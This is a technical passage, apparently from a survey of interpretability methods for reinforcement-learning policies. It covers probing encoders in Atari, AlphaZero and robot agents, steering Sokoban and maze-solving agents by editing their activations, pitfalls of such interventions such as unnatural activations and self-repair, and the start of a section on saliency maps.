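In Pravetz's Go experiments, described earlier, assigning a position to another cluster changed the move 80 percent of the time in the median position, but seldom in some others, perhaps because the board left little choice. Playing random moves in the most common cluster, which covered 33.0 percent of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points, far less than in the important cluster, which came up less than half as often. The random-move test shows where good moves matter most, but it doesn't measure how much the policy depends on the cluster number, because random moves would hurt any policy in a critical position.

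Grupen's replacement test, described earlier, compares total reward over a whole episode, with c̄ as the fixed value:

E[Σ r(t) with ĉ] − E[Σ r(t) with c̄]

This captures delayed effects, but other factors also influence the result. The replacement can lead the agent into unfamiliar states, where it may do badly for other reasons. If there is a side channel, it receives each new observation and can help the policy recover from the false concept, which makes the concept look less important than it is.

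Leakage is also hard to measure because a game frame does not come with a correct action to serve as y. Researchers could use the policy's own action instead, but the formula would count some ordinary mistakes as leakage. If g misreads the ball's height and the paddle moves the wrong way, the true concepts no longer predict the action, even though f used only the named value. Grupen checked more directly by replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones at every step, and reward fell slightly. It should have fallen more if the policy had relied heavily on extra information in the predicted values. The small drop could reflect a little leakage, or f may have adapted to the usual errors in the predictions.

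The corrections in *LICORICE*, described earlier, were made to policies without a side channel. In the tag game, policies were tested both with and without one. In simulation, correcting the concepts of the side-channel policies raised their win rate from 51 to 55 percent with two robots on each side, from 55 to 57 percent with three, and from 32 to 40 percent with five. On real robots, their win rate fell from 10 percent to zero, whereas corrections had greatly helped the strict bottleneck. Zabounidis and colleagues had tried to keep concept information out of the side channel by removing its correlations with the concepts, but this removes only linear relationships, so nonlinear ones can remain.

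The contrast on real robots is weaker evidence against side channels than it looks, because the designs also had different concept lists. The side-channel policy lacked the most important concepts, the distance and direction of opponents, so nobody could correct them. The fall in its win rate from 10 percent to zero is also a difference of only two wins in 20 games. A fair test, which Zabounidis and colleagues left to future work, would give both designs the same concepts and corrections and vary only the size of the side channel.

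## How does a probe show what an encoder has stored?

Most trained policies have no concept layer, so finding out whether the encoder stores ball height requires looking for it after training. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to detect it. Language model researchers made probes popular, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's weaknesses in that field, many of which also arise with policies.

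### Fitting and scoring a probe

To probe a Pong agent for ball height, a researcher would:

1. let the agent play many episodes, saving the latent vector z for each frame along with the true ball height c from the console's memory;
2. set some whole episodes aside for testing;
3. freeze the encoder and fit a small model that predicts c from z on the remaining episodes;
4. measure the model's errors on the test episodes.

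Each episode has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If they were split between the two sets, the probe could score well on the test set by memorising training frames.

For a quantity such as height, the small model is usually a linear regression,

ĉ = w·z + b

with w and b chosen to minimise the average of (c − ĉ)². If z is long, researchers add a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't fit chance patterns. The usual score is

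R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of c. A perfect probe scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0. R² has no units, so it doesn't tell an engineer whether a robot's estimated position was off by a millimetre or a metre. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) therefore reports average errors in centimetres, degrees and metres per second.

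For a category, such as which room a character is in, a linear classifier gives each class k a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

s(k) = w(k)·z + b(k)

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)), summed over all classes j

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can be misleading here. Suppose there are five rooms and the character spends 90 percent of its time in one of them. A probe that ignores z and always names that room is 90 percent accurate. The F1 score exposes this. For each class it combines precision P (how often the probe is right when it names the class) with recall R (how many of the class's true cases it finds):

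F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A probe that always predicts the most common room has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 for that room, so its F1 there is about 0.95. Its F1 is 0 for each of the other four rooms, so macro F1, the plain average over the five classes, is about 0.19.

Another remedy is to rescale accuracy. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, reports

recovery = (accuracy − m) / (1 − m)

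where m is the accuracy of always naming the most common class. In the five-room example, a probe with 95 percent accuracy has a recovery of only 0.5.

### What each control rules out

A high score might reflect what the encoder learned, but it might also come from the observation, the network's architecture or the probe itself. Controls separate these possibilities. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied several of them to IRIS, a network that predicts how an Atari game will continue. These are the R² scores for Breakout, where the player moves a paddle sideways to bounce a ball at bricks:

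| What the probe receives | Ball, horizontal | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Activations of an untrained model | −1.21 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| IRIS activations, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS activations, small neural network | 0.91 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Comparing a probe on the encoder's activations with one on the raw observation shows whether the encoder made the feature easier to read. A linear model can already find the paddle from the pixels, so IRIS's near-perfect paddle score is not evidence of learning. The ball result does suggest learning, because only the trained model's activations gave a useful prediction.

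The size of the improvement for the ball is less certain. The raw-pixel probe's R² of −1.31 means its squared error was more than twice that of always guessing the average, which suggests that it fitted chance patterns in the training data. Each image has 4,096 pixels, and each probe had only 8,000 training frames. A stronger penalty on the weights might have narrowed the gap.

Probing an untrained copy of the network tests whether the architecture alone explains the result. A convolutional network with random weights still preserves much of an image's layout, so a probe can often locate objects in its output.

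Shuffling the labels breaks the link between activations and feature, so any remaining success must come from the probe or from a faulty test. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a related control from random labels that only the probe itself can learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real feature − accuracy on the control task

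If a probe is 90 percent accurate on the real feature and 85 percent accurate on random labels, its flexibility could explain most of its success.

Limiting the probe's size addresses the same problem. A large probe could learn to find the ball even from raw pixels, so its success would not show what the encoder had stored. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on part-of-speech labelling, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective.

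A linear probe misses features that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Zhang also probed DIAMOND, another model that predicts Atari games. In one of its later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scored −0.27, while a small neural network probe scored 0.91.

### Atari encoders and their game variables

In 2019, Anand and colleagues built a benchmark based on probing. They used the source code of 22 Atari games to identify 308 variables in the console's memory, such as the positions of characters and the number of lives left. Each variable is one byte, so each probe was a linear classifier with 256 possible outputs. Each probe was trained on 35,000 frames and tested on 10,000 frames that did not duplicate any of the training frames. They left out variables that barely changed, since these are easy to guess.

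The encoders all had the same architecture and a latent vector of 256 numbers, but they differed in training. None of those in this table learned from reward, and the frames came from an agent that moved at random:

| Encoder | F1, all games | F1, Pong | F1, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common value) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Untrained | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Trained to reconstruct the frame | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
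| Trained to predict the next frame | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Trained to match patches of consecutive frames | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Trained on the true variables | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

Encoders trained to reconstruct the frame had a slightly lower average probe score than untrained encoders. A ball covers only a few pixels, so an encoder can omit it and still reconstruct the frame well. Encoders trained to match consecutive frames could do so in Boxing using only the on-screen clock. One such encoder scored 0.79 for the clock but between 0.04 and 0.19 for the boxers' coordinates. The best method in the table reduced this problem by matching small patches of the image.

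Anand and colleagues also probed the encoders of PPO agents after long training, using frames from the agents' own play. The probes' average F1 was 0.27, lower than the 0.38 for an untrained encoder on the same frames. In Pong, the agent scored a perfect 21, but the F1 for its encoder was 0.09, about the same as the untrained encoder's 0.10.

The Pong agent must have extracted some information about the ball and paddles. The probe may have missed it because F1 counts only exact matches, so a probe that is always one pixel off scores zero, even though controlling a paddle requires less precision. The encoder may also store positions nonlinearly, or store only the distance between ball and paddle. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent never earned any reward, F1 was 0.07 after training and 0.68 without it, so training seems to have made the variables harder to read. Anand and colleagues call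 these results preliminary.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether its network had still learned to encode concepts that human players use. Each concept was a function that computes a number from a position. Some were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. Others came from the chess program Stockfish 8, including its overall score for the position.

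The positions came from 100,000 human games. Each probe trained on up to 100,000 positions and was tested on 30,000 others. The split was by position rather than by game, so a probe could memorise positions from the same game as a test position, but with about one training position per game, this was probably a minor problem. Because the same positions were used throughout, a change in a probe's score had to come from the network and not from a change in AlphaZero's style of play.

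The network has 20 residual blocks, each of which outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers. McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe for every concept, at every block and at many points during a million training steps. A penalty on the probe weights, λ · Σ|w|, pushed most of them to zero. Plotting the scores by block and training step showed where and when each concept became readable. Block zero, which is the raw input, and step zero, which is the untrained network, served as controls. Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere.

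Many concepts remained hard to decode until about training step 32,000 and then became much easier. In the trained network, probe scores usually rose through the early blocks and levelled off around the tenth. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer early version, reports that from step 64,000 onwards, probes after the tenth block predicted Stockfish's overall score with an R² above 0.75. Probes for whether the opponent could checkmate in one move kept improving through the later blocks, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead.

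Measures of threats and of material (the pieces each side has), by contrast, were easiest to decode in the early blocks of the well-trained network and much harder to decode later. The network may have used this information and discarded it, or converted it into a nonlinear form. Either way, a researcher who probed only the last block would have missed it.

AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time as the probe scores. Between training steps 25,000 and 60,000, the network began playing many standard opening moves. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who had not seen the probe results, judged that the earlier version had only a crude understanding of material and the later one a solid grasp of it.

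McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's predicted Stockfish score was furthest from the real one. In 12 of these, the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish handles such exchanges by searching further ahead, so its scoring function doesn't need to anticipate the capture, but AlphaZero's network apparently does anticipate it.

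### When reward does not teach the state

AlphaZero learned its concepts without labels, but other agents fail to learn even a very simple state. Allchin tested this with small puzzles whose true state is always known. In one, the agent sees a stream of zeros and ones, about half of which it chooses while the rest are random. It earns a reward only if the total number of ones is even at the end, so it has to remember whether the count so far is odd or even.

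Allchin trained PPO agents on 153 randomly generated puzzles with three to seven states, and counted a probe failure when average recovery was below 0.5. In 103 puzzles, no symbol sends two states to the same next state, so the agent can never safely forget the past. Agents failed the probe in 86 of these puzzles and in 20 of the other 50.

Two checks provide stronger evidence of these failures than a low score alone. When Allchin trained the same type of network on the true answers, it learned the state, so the network was large enough. When small neural networks replaced the linear probes, 103 of the 106 failures remained, so nonlinear storage explains few of them. Allchin proposes that the failures occur because random symbols hide the effect of earlier choices. In the odd-or-even puzzle, a single random symbol makes both outcomes equally likely, so the reward provides little information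 about the choices made before that symbol.

The agent reached at least 85 percent of the best achievable success rate in only two of the 106 cases where the probe failed to decode the state. Conversely, in a puzzle about whether the stream ends in 1000, the probe decoded the state well, but the agent reached only 41 percent of the best achievable rate.

Recent work has often probed robot policies. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) fits probes to a policy that follows written instructions, and the probes predict how the state is about to change. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses linear probes to monitor similar policies while they run. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026) fits one probe for 24 physical quantities and another for the six numbers in the agent's action, because an encoder might preserve one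 set better than the other.

As in AlphaZero, more training can make a feature harder to read. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) probed a network trained on recordings of goal-directed behaviour without goal labels. Linear probes could decode the current subgoal from deep in the network, but they did worse after more than 100,000 training steps.

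### Training a policy to keep physical variables readable

Designers can also make a feature readable by adding a probe's error to the training loss. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) did this for a network that predicts a simple game, and the chosen variables, such as the player's height and speed, became easier to decode.

*SleepWalking*, mentioned earlier for its reconstruction targets, applies a similar idea to a walking policy that has no camera. A recurrent network compresses the robot's past readings and actions into a latent vector h. PPO trains the policy on reward, while a decoder learns to predict privileged information y about the next step from h:

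L = L(PPO) + λ · ‖W(y − ŷ)‖²

The targets are the body's velocity, noise-free sensor readings and the height of the ground at 54 points. W puts these quantities on comparable scales. The decoder is needed only during training, and the policy never receives its predictions.

The readable information could have disappeared between h and the action. To check, the researchers froze the policy for a humanoid robot and fitted linear probes to three successive layers, using separate simulated environments for training and testing. These are the R² scores in the last layer before the action:

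| Feature | True value | Decoder's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Body velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Joint velocity | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Ground height, all points | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Forward slope | 0.66 | 0.93 |

The scores for the true values are the better measure of what the policy stores about the world, because the decoder's predictions are computed from h and so are easier to recover from later layers even when they are wrong. When the robot first hit a stair, for example, the decoder estimated the slope at 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. Its estimate then rose above 0.5 before moving back towards the true value over about the next half-second.

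*SleepWalking* reports no probes of an untrained network or of a policy trained on reward alone, so we can't tell how much of this information the reconstruction loss added. The training results do suggest that the loss was useful. Removing all the reconstruction targets lowered the return and the difficulty of the terrain the robots reached. With the targets, the robots peaked at an average terrain level of 5.54, compared with 4.82 for the DreamWaQ design and 5.89 for a policy that received the true ground heights.

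*SleepWalking* also links recoverability to the best return a policy could achieve. Suppose a decoder g recovers y exactly from h. Any policy that uses the current observation and y then has an equivalent that uses the observation and h, because the second policy can compute g(h) and act on the result. So h allows a return at least as high as y does. If the recovery is imperfect, the best return with y exceeds the best return with h by at most

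2 · r · L · √(C · ε) / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the average squared reconstruction error and r is the largest possible reward per step, ignoring its sign. L limits how sharply the action probabilities change when y changes. C limits how much more often the policy with y meets any situation than the data used to measure ε did.

The proof bounds the average error in y by √(C · ε) over the situations that the policy with y encounters. Multiplying by L bounds the resulting change in action probabilities, and the remaining factors bound the reward lost over time. The result assumes that the policy network can represent the decoder and the original policy combined.

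In practice the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, it equals 20,000 · r · L · √(C · ε), but two returns cannot differ by more than 200 · r. The bound therefore improves on this limit only when L · √(C · ε) is below 0.01. It also compares the best possible policies, which PPO may not find.

### What a probe's score leaves open

Probing can find only features that someone thought to list. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* points out that studying AlphaZero through human concepts can reveal only knowledge that people share with it. In McGrath and colleagues' study, most scores stopped rising around the tenth block, so much of what the last ten blocks compute probably lies outside their list. Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for features without such a list, but someone still has to work out what each feature means.

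A low score has several possible causes besides missing information. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that marks a capturable queen on the queen's square. A probe that can use only a few activations might cover the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest. R² would then be below 1 even though the network had stored all the information.

A probe can score well by using a feature that is correlated with the one it is meant to detect. In Pong, a probe for the ball's height might succeed on an encoder that stores only the height of the opponent's paddle. Testing on new episodes doesn't expose the mistake, because the paddle follows the ball in those too. The researcher would need to test the probe on frames in which the ball and paddle are at very different heights.

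A high probe score also doesn't show that the policy uses the feature, since the policy head has its own weights and may ignore what the probe reads. To show that the policy uses it, researchers have to intervene, as they have on agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

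## Does information that a probe can find also drive the agent's actions?

A probe's weights give a direction in the space of activations, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's prediction. If a policy uses ball height in the form the probe found, moving its latent vector along the ball-height direction should change its behaviour as if the ball had risen. To test this, researchers pause the network partway through its calculation and replace the activations g with

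g′ = g + α · w(k)

where w(k) holds the probe's weights for class k, such as "the ball is high", and α sets the strength of the edit. The rest of the network then runs as usual. The probe's score for class k is w(k)·g, so the edit raises it by α · ‖w(k)‖².

In the earlier two-coordinate Pong example, the latent vector is (5, 1) and the score for "move up" is ball height minus paddle height, or 4. A perfect probe for ball height has the direction (1, 0). Adding twice that direction gives (7, 1), and the score rises to 6. A perfect probe for the sum of the heights has the direction (1, 1). Adding twice that direction gives (7, 3), and the score is still 4. Both probes are equally accurate, but only the first direction affects the action.

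A changed action is weak evidence on its own that the agent uses the information, because a large enough edit in almost any direction will disturb a network. Researchers therefore decide beforehand which behaviour the edit should produce, and repeat the experiment with edits of the same size in random directions. They also vary the edit's strength, α, since a weak edit may do nothing and a strong one may make the agent behave erratically.

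### Steering an agent that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent moves around walls in an 8-by-8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays this game well, although no part of it was designed to look ahead. The agent uses a 2019 design called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A convolutional encoder reads the board and passes its output to three recurrent layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square. These layers run three times before each move and carry their contents over to the next move. The agent learned from reward alone, over 250 million steps of experience.

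If such an agent plans, its layers should contain information about what will happen on each square. Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never";
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both describe the future, so the experimenters could label a square only after watching the rest of the episode. Each probe used 160 weights to read the 32 numbers at one square and choose among five classes. The probes trained on 3,000 episodes and were tested on 1,000 others. Bush and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse than the probes on any of the three layers. Probes that also read the eight neighbouring squares, using 1,440 weights, were hardly better at predicting from the agent's activations. The agent therefore seems to store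 information about each square's future at that square, which gave the experimenters a precise place to make their edits.

The experimenters designed levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent normally solves by the short route. In some levels the routes were paths for the agent to walk to the boxes, and in others they were paths along which to push a box. For each kind, the experimenters made 200 levels by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or box had moved that way. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

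| Layer edited | Agent redirected | Agent, random vectors | Box redirected | Box, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors redirected the agent more often than one might expect, and their success rate varied widely, with a standard deviation above 30 points. When a level has only two sensible routes, almost any disturbance along one may send the agent down the other. This makes the box result in layer 3 the most convincing in the table, although the agent results are higher.

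In another experiment, the edits made the agent play better, which is harder to explain as disturbance. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another pair at the far end. The agent failed every level because it pushed the first box onto the nearby target, which blocked the corridor. When it was forced to stand still for a few steps first, which gave its layers more time to compute, it solved most of the levels. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor had a similar effect without the extra time.

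The result of this experiment also depended on the layer. In layer 2, the vector for stepping into the corridor worked very well, but the vector for pushing the first box out of the way did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box vector worked much better than the corridor vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its planned moves at or just after layer 2, so that an edit to the agent's path in layer 3 comes too late to change the plan for the box.

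### Good predictions with little effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on another agent with the same design. This one saw the board as a small colour image and trained for about 2 billion steps. Instead of building levels for the purpose, they used the hard levels in a standard collection, and they found that these required a more precise edit:

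h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the activations and p is the probe's weights. This is the smallest change that brings the probe's score up to α, and it has no effect if the score is already α or higher. The experimenters also set the scores of the competing directions to zero.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Actions changed as intended, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
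| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target is filled next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For the direction probes, the best-case result counts a success if any of the three alternatives to the original move works without trapping a box. The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but editing the network's activations along either one rarely changed the agent's behaviour. Only edits along the box-direction probe had a strong effect. That probe also predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with about 90 percent accuracy.

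The agent's planned direction mattered much more in Bush and colleagues' study than in Taufeeque and colleagues' study. The agents differed, but the larger difference was in the tests. In the levels where Bush and colleagues redirected the agent, all the boxes were in another part of the board, so the agent could walk freely and had two workable paths. They also edited the whole short route repeatedly. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, on levels where many alternative moves would be mistakes. An agent that is pushing a box has to move the way the box moves, so its own planned direction adds little. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a simple level with two equally good paths, the agent-direction probe did steer their agent down whichever path they chose. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because the agent's planned direction matters mainly when the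 movement of a box doesn't already determine where the agent goes.

The 49.3 percent for boxes is also a conservative estimate. The agent often did not follow edits that would have left a box stuck against a wall, and it usually returned to a better route when the experimenters stopped editing. The experimenters suspect that the neighbouring squares still held the old plan, which contradicted the edited one.

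The researchers disagreed about how the agent arrives at its plan. Bush and colleagues watched the decoded plans change between steps. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and some unworkable routes disappeared. This resembles a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each competing plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that their agent does not search by comparing complete plans.

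### Reading the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the 96 channels of the network from the 2024 experiments, 32 in each recurrent layer. Each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. The researchers classed 59 of them as path channels, which show where boxes or the agent will go. For example, a high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels hold the later move.

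They then traced how the weights build a route:

1. Filters that read the image put positive values next to boxes and targets.
2. Other filters extend each route square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They continue straight ahead more readily than they turn.
3. Walls produce negative values, which the same filters pass back along the route until it fades and another can replace it.
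4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives.

To test the third step, the experimenters made the values at a wall positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. This account supports the two-ended process that Bush and colleagues had described, with the strengths of the routes partly serving as a stored value. A simple automatic method found similar channels in four other training runs.

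Individual channels in the recurrent layers were readable even though reward gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates, possibly because these layers apply nonlinear functions to each channel separately. The earlier argument about rotation fits the opening encoder better. Its two convolutional layers have no nonlinear step between or after them, so its coordinates are arbitrary, and the researchers had to multiply its weights by those of the next layer to interpret them.

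Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much the path channels matter by erasing what those channels carried over from the previous step, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

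They also edited the channels directly and compared the results with the best-case figures for the probes. Editing the agent-movement channels changed the action as intended in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for the probe. For box movement, the figures were 86.3 and 82.5 percent. They conclude that the earlier probes had found a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This conclusion is fair for the agent-direction probe but too strong for the box-direction probe, because the reported margins of error for that probe and the channels overlap.

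The highest score, 99.7 percent, came from four channels that hold the next action. This is weak evidence about planning, because these channels are the last stage before the output and changing them is close to changing the action itself. The researchers gave better evidence that they understood the planning process by extending it. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, walls included, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they strengthened the route-extending filters by a factor of 1.4 and gave the network an output stage that works on larger boards.

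### Moving the cheese in a maze agent's activations

Researchers can also find a feature without a probe, by looking at activation maps. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that other researchers had trained with PPO to find a piece of cheese in a maze. The agent sees a 64-by-64 colour image and has 15 convolutional layers. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in total. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the cheese when the experimenters moved it.

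Next, Mini and colleagues replaced the 11 channels' values with ones recorded in a different maze. If the channels matter only because they locate the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make no difference. They tested this in 200 mazes, at the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner, where the cheese had always been during training. The agent's most likely action changed in 40 percent of cases when the values came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels also carry a little information about something else.

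Then they set a single activation in one channel to +5.5, at the position of a square they had chosen. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they calculated the probability of each correct move along the direct path to a square and took the geometric mean. Averaged over all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, it was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. These numbers are less impressive than they look. At 0.647 per move, the chance of following a ten-move path without a single deviation is

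0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013

or about 1 percent, although an agent that strays may still arrive. Control was weakest for squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner.

Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese outside the 11 channels. They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and the agent often behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding it had no effect, so a direction that weakens a behaviour when subtracted may not strengthen it when added.

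### Edits that activate unused parts of the network

An edit can also produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Suppose that ball height in Pong always lies between 0 and 10, and that a policy's head responds to it only through a unit that computes max(0, height − 10). In normal play this unit always outputs zero, so the policy ignores the ball's height. If an experimenter changes the height from 8 to 14, the unit outputs 4 and the paddle moves up. The edit works by activating a pathway that is never active in normal play, so the result doesn't show that the policy normally uses ball height.

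Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that edits easily produce activations that a network would never produce itself. Imagine that the natural activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Take the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r). Both points lie on the circle, but the combined point (r, r) is at a distance of

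√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

from the centre, well outside it. Copying channels from one maze to another, as Mini and colleagues did, can therefore create an unnatural combination even though every number in it is natural. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in language models under three common kinds of intervention. Many are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and that layer's output is unchanged. The harmful departures are those that activate hidden pathways, as in the Pong example.

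It is hard to measure how often edits succeed through pathways that a network doesn't normally use, because nobody knows all the pathways in a real network. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every unedited test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful edits had relied on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than other successful edits did, so distance from natural activations failed as a warning sign.

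In a better test, Liu and Chen kept each unit in the later layers within the range it shows on ordinary inputs and checked whether the edit still worked. The test caught most of the planted pathways that drove individual units out of their normal range. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did for one kind of edit in a grammar task.

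Liu and Chen made the worst-affected edits with a method that trains the direction itself to produce the desired answer, which tends to find hidden pathways if they exist. The Sokoban probes carry less of this risk because they learned their directions by predicting events in ordinary play. However, Bush and colleagues found that success fell when the edit strength, α, was too high, and they attribute this to unnatural activations. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues chose the α with the largest effect, which could favour an unnatural route to the intended action. The same clamping test could be run on either agent, since it needs only a record of the activations in normal play.

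### Backup pathways

Interventions can also make a feature look less important than it is. Researchers often remove a component and measure how much performance drops, but other parts of the network may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that in a language model, removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example of how to measure this compensation. If a component adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

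A newer analysis, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), argues that some of this apparent repair is opposition between components that existed before the ablation. If one component adds 0.5 and a second responds by subtracting 0.3, removing the first also stops the second from subtracting. The score then falls by 0.2, as in the example above, even though no component has taken over the first one's work. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to look at what the second component does in the intact network.

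The maze agent presents an equivalent problem, because some of its cheese-tracking happens outside the 11 channels that Mini and colleagues located. If they edit those channels to point to one square while the real cheese is on another, the remaining pathways still steer the agent toward the real cheese, and the edit appears weaker than it would alone. They removed the cheese from the maze for the measurements that gave 0.647 and 0.695.

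## What do saliency maps show, and how far can they be trusted?

A saliency map gives each pixel in an input image an attribution, a score for how much that pixel contributed to the network's output, and displays the scores as a heat map. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) classes these maps as local explanations because each one explains a single action. Researchers have also computed attributions for a hidden layer of an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun, but most work on policies uses attributions for the input pixels.

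### One output, two rankings

Suppose that an agent's value function is V = 2x₁ − x₂ and that the current input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so V = −1. Gradient attribution gives each input the score

S(i) = ∂V/∂x(i)

which is 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. Another method sets each input to zero in turn and records how much V changes:

V(1, 3) − V(0, 3) = −1 − (−3) = 2

V(1, 3) − V(1, 0) = −1 − 2 = −3

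Now x₂ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how much V would change if an input moved slightly, which matters to an engineer worried about sensor noise. Setting inputs to zero measures how much each input's current value adds to V compared with zero, which helps explain why V is negative here.

The second answer depends on the replacement value. If x₂ is nearly always 3, 3 is a more natural replacement than 0, and using it reduces the contribution of x₂ to zero. Images have the same problem, because a black patch can look like empty space in one game and an object in another.

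Gradients can miss large effects. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 console so that gradients can pass through it, and its memory and screen match a reference emulator exactly on 64 games. In Space Invaders the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the ordinary gradient from joystick to screen is zero, because the console places the cannon at a whole-numbered column and a tiny change to the input doesn't move it to the next one. When they smoothed that step, the gradient for "right" fell entirely on the cannon. They could tell that the zero was wrong because they knew how the console works, but nobody understands a trained encoder in such detail. They have not yet used the console to test attribution methods on a trained agent.

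### Blurring patches and hiding objects

Many maps of Atari agents come from a method that Samuel Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2018. It mixes the frame I with a blurred copy of itself around one pixel:

I′ = I · (1 − M) + blur(I) · M

M is a soft spot that is strongest at the chosen pixel and fades to zero around it. The pixel's saliency is half the squared change in the policy's output:

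S = ½ · ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

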